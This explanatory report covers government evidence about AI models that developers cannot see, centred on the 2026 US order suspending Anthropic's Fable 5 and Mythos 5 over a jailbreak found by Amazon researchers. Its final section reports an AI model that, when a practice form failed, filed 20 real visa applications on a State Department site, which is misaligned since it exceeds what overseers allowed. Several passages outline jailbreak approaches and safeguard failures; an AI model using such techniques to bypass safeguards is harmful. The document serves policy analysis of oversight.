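# Secret or unpublished government evidence about AI models, and how developers can respond to it

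## What it means for government evidence to be out of a developer's reach

Governments test commercial AI models, gather intelligence on people who misuse them, and receive reports about them from companies and researchers. Officials sometimes use this material to warn a developer about its own model. An official might say, for instance, that the company's newest model will help an attacker break into a bank's software if the request is worded the right way. The company's engineers can run the model as often as they like and look through what users have asked it, but they don't have the wording, the model's answer, or the name of the person who obtained it. They must decide without this information whether to restrict the model, repair it or dispute the claim. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described being in roughly this position in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government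 directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

### Jailbreaks, classifiers and the agencies that test models

Many of these warnings concern a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Those safeguards often include a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a jailbreak can get past the classifier and unlock nothing worse than routine defensive work. An official who says only that someone has jailbroken a model therefore gives the developer little information about how serious the jailbreak is.

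How much a jailbreak matters also depends on its capability gain, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak, with the same output, scores zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

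Three government bodies do most of the relevant testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its parent agency, NIST, now uses a new name for it on the web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change is in line with a late September 2026 order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", covered in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI leads the government's unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

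The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, runs the classified side of testing. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), its director uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers' participation is voluntary under the order, but the NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's equivalent of CAISI, was among the bodies that deliberately attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch to find weaknesses.

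### Four ways to be without the evidence

A full account of a finding would give the developer the prompt, the output, who found it and how, and an official's reasons for calling the output "dangerous". People tend to call whatever is missing "secret evidence". The term covers at least four situations, and a developer's prospects differ a good deal between them.

Classified evidence is the most tightly held. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the US rules, lets an authorised official classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, and the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. To read classified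 information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's formal finding that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information.

A company's head of security may hold a clearance and hear a classified finding, but be unable to repeat it to the engineers who would have to write the fix. Rewording the finding does not help, because anyone who summarises classified information must carry the original markings over to the summary. The engineers may therefore lack the prompt, the output, the source and the reasoning. They may not even learn that the finding exists. If its existence is classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny it in response to a records request.

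Developers may also be unable to see the results of the NSA's new tests. Executive Order 14409 provides for sharing the assessments with them only "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) presumes that participating companies will learn their own models' scores but warns that developers without a clearance may not.

Leaked information about classified testing can be hard to use. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a milder account, which NDTV carried in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours,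 which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model broke into the systems or only found vulnerabilities in them. Anthropic took part in the tests and may well know, but both it and the NSA declined to comment.

Other findings are unclassified but still unpublished. In October 2024 around 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in an exercise run by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The organisers completed a report, but the government never released it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Company representatives attended, so the firms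 probably saw some of the results. A developer that had stayed away would lack the prompts and outputs only because officials had chosen not to send them, since reading them would not require a clearance.

The testing framework that the White House finished in August 2026 involves both classified and merely unpublished material. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. Because it was unclassified, officials could show it to companies in an ordinary meeting.

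By contrast, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) describes a published finding from November 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The four developers at least know who is making the claim and roughly what it is, and they can answer it in public.

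Evidence can also be verbal, meaning that an official describes the finding but hands over no document, prompt or log. Anthropic complained of this in June 2026, writing that the government's letter gave no specifics and that officials had given only a spoken account of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Such an account gives the developer the gist of the prompt and perhaps some of the reasoning. But a jailbreak can depend on exact wording, and thousands of innocent requests fit the description "read this code and fix it". The developer does not know which codebase the testers used, how many attempts they needed, or what the model returned. It also has no text to check if the two sides later remember the conversation differently.

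Finally, the evidence may belong to a third party. The government that acts on a finding may not be its originator, the person or body that first produced it. Anthropic later confirmed that the report behind the June order came from researchers at Amazon. In a case like this, an official may have the prompt and the output but not feel free to share them, because another company recorded them and may have set conditions. If the developer can work out who the originator is, it can ask that company directly. If it can't, the originator's name is the most important information it lacks.

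The situations overlap. Anthropic's in June was both verbal and third-party, and the company did not say whether any of the material was classified.

### Why governments withhold

The oldest reason for secrecy is to protect sources and methods. Suppose an agency learned of a jailbreak by reading the messages of a small criminal group. If the exact prompt exists nowhere else, a developer that suddenly blocks it reveals to the group that someone is reading its messages. The same concern applies to the government's own tests. Hickok, who criticizes the classified benchmark, grants that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. In Semafor's *View*, the columnist Reed adds that early knowledge of what models can do may be valuable for cyber offence and defence, and that a government would want to keep such knowledge private anyway.

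Officials may also want to keep a working attack from spreading. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this risk by including discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique, as one of its four measures. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero on discoverability, while a public one gets the full mark, so publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating even if the model hasn't changed. This is a reason to keep the prompt from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from the one company that can block it.

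Separately, duties to whoever supplied a finding may really prevent an official from sharing it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security, and they must protect such information at least as well as the government that supplied it does. If UK AISI passed a finding to Washington in confidence, an American official could not simply forward it to a developer in California. A US agency that produces a classified document can also mark it so that no other agency may pass it on without permission. Executive Order 14409 promises confidentiality and intellectual property protections to developers who submit models for testing, so a finding that drew on one company's unreleased model could be difficult to show to a rival.

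Some findings are not settled yet. An agency may have a single alarming output, not know how reliably it recurs, and reasonably fear being wrong in public. In discussing the White House framework, Reed argues that the government has no mature method to hide, because the science of evaluating these models is still young. Anthropic observed in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, which left governments with no agreed standard for when to act.

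Executive Order 13526 bars US officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The prohibition does not apply to an official who leaves an unclassified report unreleased. Unnamed sources familiar with the 2024 NIST exercise told WIRED, in comments relayed by The Decoder, that the findings stayed unpublished to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

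### Claims about a model and claims about an adversary

How much a developer needs the missing evidence depends on what the evidence is supposed to prove. If the claim is that the model will do a certain thing when given certain inputs, the developer can in principle test it on its own computers. But the developer has only its own records to check a claim that an adversary has used, stolen or plans to use the model, and those records cover a small part of what happens in the world.

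In a hypothetical case, an official tells a company that its model will write code to sabotage a hospital's equipment if the user presents the job as a translation exercise. The company's testers can write several hundred such translation requests and see which ones get past the classifier. They can try the same task on rival models to estimate how much capability the company's model adds, and they can search stored conversations for users who have already tried the translation framing. If one of the testers' prompts works, they have confirmed the claim and can start fixing the problem without the official's evidence.

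If none works, they have learned much less. They may have missed the right wording, or the official's testers may have used a different version of the model. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give CAISI copies with the safeguards stripped back. A result from such a copy shows what the underlying model can do, but not that the safeguards on the public version fail. A developer that does not know which copy the testers used could spend weeks looking for a flaw that the public version doesn't have.

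Suppose instead the official says that a foreign intelligence service has been using the model, through accounts in the names of shell companies, to prepare an attack on a power utility. The company can look for clusters of accounts with shared payment details or network addresses, and read what those accounts asked for. With luck, it finds a few that fit the official's description and closes them. It still cannot tell who employs the people behind those accounts, or whether they are the people the official meant.

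A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence of innocence. The records may no longer exist. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so records of events four months ago may well have been deleted. If the service stole a copy of the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no logs of that use. If the claim concerns a plan that nobody has acted on yet, the developer may have nothing to search for. In all these cases, the government or its source holds whatever proof exists.

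Officials and journalists sometimes mix the two kinds of claim. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* described the administration's case for the June order, which rested on a jailbreak, and also noted reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. Anthropic could test the jailbreak by running prompts. To check the reports about the Chinese group, it would have had to search its access records, which might not show who was using an account.

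## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers meant to stop users from using that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's strongest models to find and fix software flaws. By the night of 12 June, Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer.

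Officials and the company describe those days differently, and many of the people who described them to reporters would not give their names.

### The weeks before the release

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor before the June order. Months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought contract terms barring the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the June order (*They screwed us*, 2026).

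A second dispute was over who could use Mythos. Anthropic opened Glasswing in April with 12 American partners, then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. It later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic afterwards told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports suggested that the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The government has published nothing to support the suspicion.

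The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut the firm off without any such threat. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was also pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted the controls before anyone at Amazon had tested the model, and the jailbreak gave them an opportunity to impose them.

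It is also unclear what the government had agreed to. One source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the 9 June release several times and that they hadn't objected. According to Axios, Anthropic says it had explicit approval. Neither side has released the messages that would show whether officials approved the release or only didn't object to it. An administration official complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed on 2 June, but did not say what honouring a voluntary scheme would have required.

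### How Amazon's finding reached the White House

Amazon is a Glasswing partner and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the week of the release, its researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, so Anthropic may have heard about the jailbreak from Amazon before it heard from the government.

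On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials scheduled for another purpose. According to two sources familiar with Amazon, he mentioned the vulnerability, and the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He described the Fable jailbreak but also stressed, the sources said, that the cyber capabilities of every leading AI model worried him.

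Other sources gave a more urgent account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They said Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on how its researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios did not name these companies or say what they reported. They may have found their own jailbreaks or only passed on their worries about Amazon's. On 12 June, Anthropic believed that someone had shared a single potential jailbreak with the government.

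Amazon would not discuss any of this, saying only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. The public learned the finding's source on 13 June, when the Wall Street Journal identified Amazon's researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

On the morning of 12 June, Amazon had the prompts and outputs. The government had Amazon's report, if Axios's sources are right, and whatever the other five companies had told it.

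### Friday, 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5, without success. A source on Anthropic's side instead said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. A source familiar with Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that nobody had mentioned such a threat before. The accounts can both be true only if the morning's talks were about the jailbreak and officials first called it a national security matter in the afternoon.

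Accounts also differ on what officials demanded. Herrera and Nolan write that the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, whereas Axios's source on Anthropic's side mentioned only removal. The difference affects how much evidence the company needed. Anthropic could take the models offline without knowing what was wrong with them, but its engineers would need at least the gist of the prompt to fix the jailbreak.

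Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had several calls with senior officials. He argued that Amazon's bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak of the safeguards, according to Politico reporting relayed by Fortune. His colleagues added that the bypass was simple and that users could get the same results from other models. The officials answered that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

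One of the calls came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls. An unnamed US official told Axios that Lutnick called Amodei on President Trump's instructions, said the problem needed to be solved quickly, and warned him that a letter was coming (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, or sending it to any destination abroad, "until further notice", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence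 purposes, but did not explain why these two models called for such controls. Bloomberg's report therefore supports Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specifics.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic presented the total shutdown as a side effect of the order. But according to Axios, Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Neither man has publicly confirmed the exchange.

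### Who held what that night

Anthropic published its first statement the same evening. Besides complaining about the verbal evidence, it said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and read a report it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic also gave the report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who discussed its contents with journalists within a day.

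Anthropic was therefore in a better position than the phrase "verbal evidence" suggests. It did not say who had given it the report. The most likely source is Amazon, which had already contacted Anthropic, because Anthropic says the government gave it nothing in writing except the letter. But Anthropic had no official confirmation that this report was the reason for the order. Even if it tested every prompt in the report, it would not know whether officials were relying on something else, such as a call with one of the other five companies or a test of their own.

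The US official who spoke to Axios said that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that somebody had to address the issue. The official did not say what the tests showed, or whether they came before or after Lutnick signed the letter. If they came after, the government restricted two commercial products without first checking Amazon's claim itself, relying only on what Amazon and perhaps a handful of others had told it.

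Nobody has shown that the evidence behind the order was classified. Amazon, a private company, wrote the report. Anthropic passed it to an outside expert without any known objection from officials, and neither side has described it as secret. Lutnick relied on national security law, but a department can do that using only unclassified facts. The results of the government's own tests could be classified, particularly if the NSA took part, but no official has said so.

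Some readers connected the order with a real classified matter, the NSA's test of Mythos. The Next Web (2026) dates Senator Warner's remark that the model "broke into" classified systems to 11 June, the day of Jassy's calls. The remark spread widely about a week after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, the author who had first reported it then issued a correction, explaining that the break-in was part of an authorised test in which the NSA had combined Mythos with other tools. The test is relevant to how capable Mythos is, but not to whether Fable 5's safeguards hold. No official has given it as a reason for the order.

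Reports also gave suspected Chinese access to Mythos as an explanation for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported the suspicion but could not establish which organisation had gained access or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier request to cut off the telecommunications firm, which a source close to Anthropic confirmed. The spokesperson may have meant only the conversations about the June order, or officials may have requested the cut-off without giving a reason.

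### The officials' case

The administration never published a full defence of the order, so this account of its reasons relies on remarks to reporters, nearly all anonymous, and on posts by David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump. In the central complaint, Sacks wrote that the government had been warned that Fable 5 could be jailbroken and had told Anthropic, and that Amodei replied that the jailbreak wasn't serious. Sacks accused the company of refusing to fix it. He also said the problem "should be easily resolved" and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

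A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything". Another said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. No transcript is public, and an engineer's explanation that a bypass is minor can easily sound like a refusal to someone who has asked for it to be fixed.

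Officials also said that Anthropic knew somebody might jailbreak the model and released it anyway. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one of them told Axios. Anthropic doesn't dispute that it knew. It wrote at launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks and that probably no developer can, and it relied on several layers of defence to make them rare, narrow or expensive. The company and the officials disagree over whether a developer may knowingly release a model on those terms. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no current technique can provide.

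The government's best argument is a reply to Anthropic's point about other models. An administration official told Axios that the White House did not regard rival models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the handful of bugs in Amazon's report matters less than the capability of the model behind the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before. If someone gets past the safeguards on such a model and obtains only something trivial, that is limited reassurance, because the next person may obtain something worse. An official with hours to decide and no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks could reasonably have preferred to shut off access to the model first and study the jailbreak afterwards.

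That argument still depends on the factual claim that the technique, or some variation of it, would reach the dangerous abilities. Amazon's report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, doesn't show this. The government's own tests might show it, but it hasn't released them.

In remarks that CyberScoop published, Senator Warner questioned whether objective national security concerns were driving the order. He pointed out that the administration had often been willing to weaken export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. His question is fair given that history, but he offered no evidence about how officials had reached the decision.

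### The security experts' letter

Moussouris was the first outsider to assess the finding publicly. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions any defender would ask. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes her as having found the jailbreak easy. She and Anthropic agree on what the report contains, but she got it from Anthropic, and Amazon has not given its own description.

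On Sunday, 14 June, security professionals sent an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, said in *On Fable and Export Controls* that it accepted the right of states to regulate their companies and wanted a more grounded and transparent process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 signatories, including heads of corporate security and vendors. SC Media reported that the number soon passed 100.

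The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wrote that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which should not count as an offensive capability, and that people could do the same work with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models, or an openly available Chinese model. They said withholding such tools would leave programmers slower than their adversaries at finding and fixing flaws in both new and decades-old code. They asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

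The argument about defenders doesn't depend on the evidence in this case. Anyone who maintains software has to ask where its flaws are, and a model that won't answer is less useful to them. The claim about what the jailbreak enabled is weaker, because it relies on a document that Moussouris had read and the other signatories may not have. A hundred signatures therefore don't mean that a hundred people checked the claim independently. The letter also didn't address the official's worry about what else the technique might unlock.

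### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday, 14 June. On Monday they met officials at the Commerce Department, and further meetings were due with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place, but the two sides later resumed them. The researchers and engineers did much of the work, with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, going through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists, according to one of Axios's sources.

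The evidence was at first verbal, but at some point in these weeks Anthropic saw the material itself. In its second statement, the company said it had reviewed "the report and evidence" with the government and Amazon. It did not say when officials first shared the material or whether they shared everything they had.

The two sides disagree about how the repairs went. The US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might have said both things, since safeguards can be stronger than those on any other model and still fall short of what an agency wants for this one. CAISI has published neither assessment, so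 the evidence for them is the word of an unnamed official and of the company under review.

### The return of the models and its terms

Mythos 5 returned first, although it was the version with fewer safeguards and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. This made sense as a way to control who had access. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed under the full restrictions. The next day, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to clear Fable 5, although other agencies had judged it safe, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that officials had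 promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then it had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks". In export control, diversion usually means goods reaching someone other than the approved recipient. The phrase fits a worry about Chinese access at least as well as one about a jailbreak, and Lutnick doesn't say which he meant in the published parts of his letters.

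Reuters saw the 30 June letter, and the German broadcaster DW summarised its account of the terms. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to meet these obligations or if circumstances change. The second condition is broad enough that it could cover a new jailbreak or a new suspicion about a customer. Anthropic agreed to share what it learns, but none of the reported terms requires the government to show Anthropic its evidence next time or to say how serious a jailbreak must be before it acts. Lutnick described the outcome more loosely on X, writing that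 the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

More agencies examined the evidence when the government lifted the order than when it imposed it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). The official who spoke to Axios said that the heads of various agencies had approved Anthropic's changes one after another before the models returned.

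### Anthropic's two statements compared

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It added that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either benign responses or minor findings, and that none had led to a harmful result.

Anthropic described the same report again on 30 June, adding that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. Writing exploit code is closer than finding a flaw to what the classifiers were meant to prevent, though defenders also write such code to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic did not change its view of the severity. It still classes what Amazon obtained as routine defensive work, and says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

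The gap could have an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have read the report in a hurry and based its first description on the demonstration, which perhaps showed only the bug-finding. It may have seen the code and thought it too minor to mention. Or it may have learned of the code only in the later review with Amazon. Nothing published shows that the company knew of the code on 12 June and chose to leave it out.

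Even so, if the code was in Amazon's report from the start, officials who had read the report could see that Anthropic's public account left out its most serious item, while they were accusing the company of not taking the matter seriously. The experts' letter had the same weakness, since they told the government that the jailbreak enabled nothing beyond code review. Officials resented the public rebuttal. Axios listed the blog post, and Anthropic's recruitment of an outside expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", among the things that made the quarrel worse.

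Anthropic had good reasons to speak at once. It had just cut off customers around the world and owed them an explanation, it had filed for a public share offering, and if it had stayed silent, officials could have described the flaw unchallenged. But it could have spoken just as quickly and claimed less. "We have seen one demonstration, and it found minor bugs" would still have been true after the discovery of the exploit code. Anthropic instead said that nothing disclosed to it went beyond benign responses and minor findings. That claim was much riskier, because a single further output could undermine it, and Anthropic did not yet know how many outputs there were.

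## The channels through which governments give threat information to AI developers

In June 2026, Amazon's finding reached the White House and Anthropic informally, and no rules governed what anyone should share. Several standing channels already existed, and officials have since added more.

These channels differ in who runs them, what information they carry, its direction and form, and whether sharing is mandatory. Direction matters most to a developer trying to check a claim, because most channels the US government set up in 2026 carry information from companies to officials.

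### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export controls on Fable 5. The order covers a clearinghouse for software flaws, a classified benchmark and a scheme for early access to models.

In section 2(d), Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies include the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software flaws, checks that reported vulnerabilities are real, decides which to fix first and distributes the patches.

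The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was twelve days after the deadline. Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving vulnerability reports from several industries, and promised defenders "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information". Participation is voluntary.

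Nothing published shows that Gold Eagle takes jailbreaks. Section 2(d) covers only software vulnerabilities, and the launch announcement doesn't mention jailbreaks. Some broader descriptions could include them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "AI-related vulnerabilities and threats", and CyberScoop refers to AI cyber threat information. But the clearinghouse's procedure suits ordinary software. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, thousands of organisations need the same patch. A jailbreak of Fable 5 affects a model on servers that Anthropic controls, so other companies have no patch to install.

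Gold Eagle could have passed any new software flaws in Amazon's report to the people who maintain the software, but it had no stated procedure for giving Anthropic the prompts it needed.

Developers would be more interested in the results of the NSA's classified benchmark under section 3(a). But the order tells officials to share those results only "as appropriate", and it sets no criteria for what is appropriate, no deadline and no minimum content. A developer could receive a full record of the tasks its model attempted or a single sentence saying that the model counts as a covered frontier model. If it received only the sentence, it would know that the NSA considered its model dangerous but not which ability to guard against. It could not insist on more, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

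Under section 3(b), developers can voluntarily ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early, which may be well before any public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on 1 March, officials could have it from 30 January.

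The order protects the confidentiality of what the developer submits, but Section 3(b) does not require officials to tell the developer what they found. Although government testers often do so anyway, a developer that signs up is relying on their goodwill or on terms it has negotiated separately.

Officials could also make claims about an adversary when trusted partners are being chosen. An official might object to a proposed partner because of intelligence that the developer cannot see, much as officials objected to the South Korean telecommunications firm before the June order. Section 3(b) gives the government and the developer a reason to discuss such a firm before it has access, but does not settle how much of the official's reasoning the developer will hear.

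Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers other laws give their departments. Lutnick's June order relied on export-control law, which section 3(c) doesn't affect. A developer might reasonably worry that information it volunteers under section 3(b) could support a compulsory order under another law. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine how the June suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

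### What officials had set up by December 2026

The White House has still not published the section 3(b) framework, so a developer that didn't review the draft can't tell whether the final version includes a promise to return test results. Pre-release testing was still voluntary in mid-November, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting in Arabic.

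Meanwhile, Trump had created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI.

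Clayton's task force coordinates agencies and advises the president, but does not test models. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that six AI companies signed in late September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is designing a system through which AI companies would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Companies may therefore get a formal way to report jailbreaks to officials, which the clearinghouse doesn't clearly offer. Reports on the design so far don't mention a way for officials to tell companies about jailbreaks that officials learn of first.

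The incident behind this work was almost the reverse of the June dispute, because the developer had the evidence and the officials needed it. A model that Anthropic was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. Officials responded by demanding that companies report such behaviour and remedy it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

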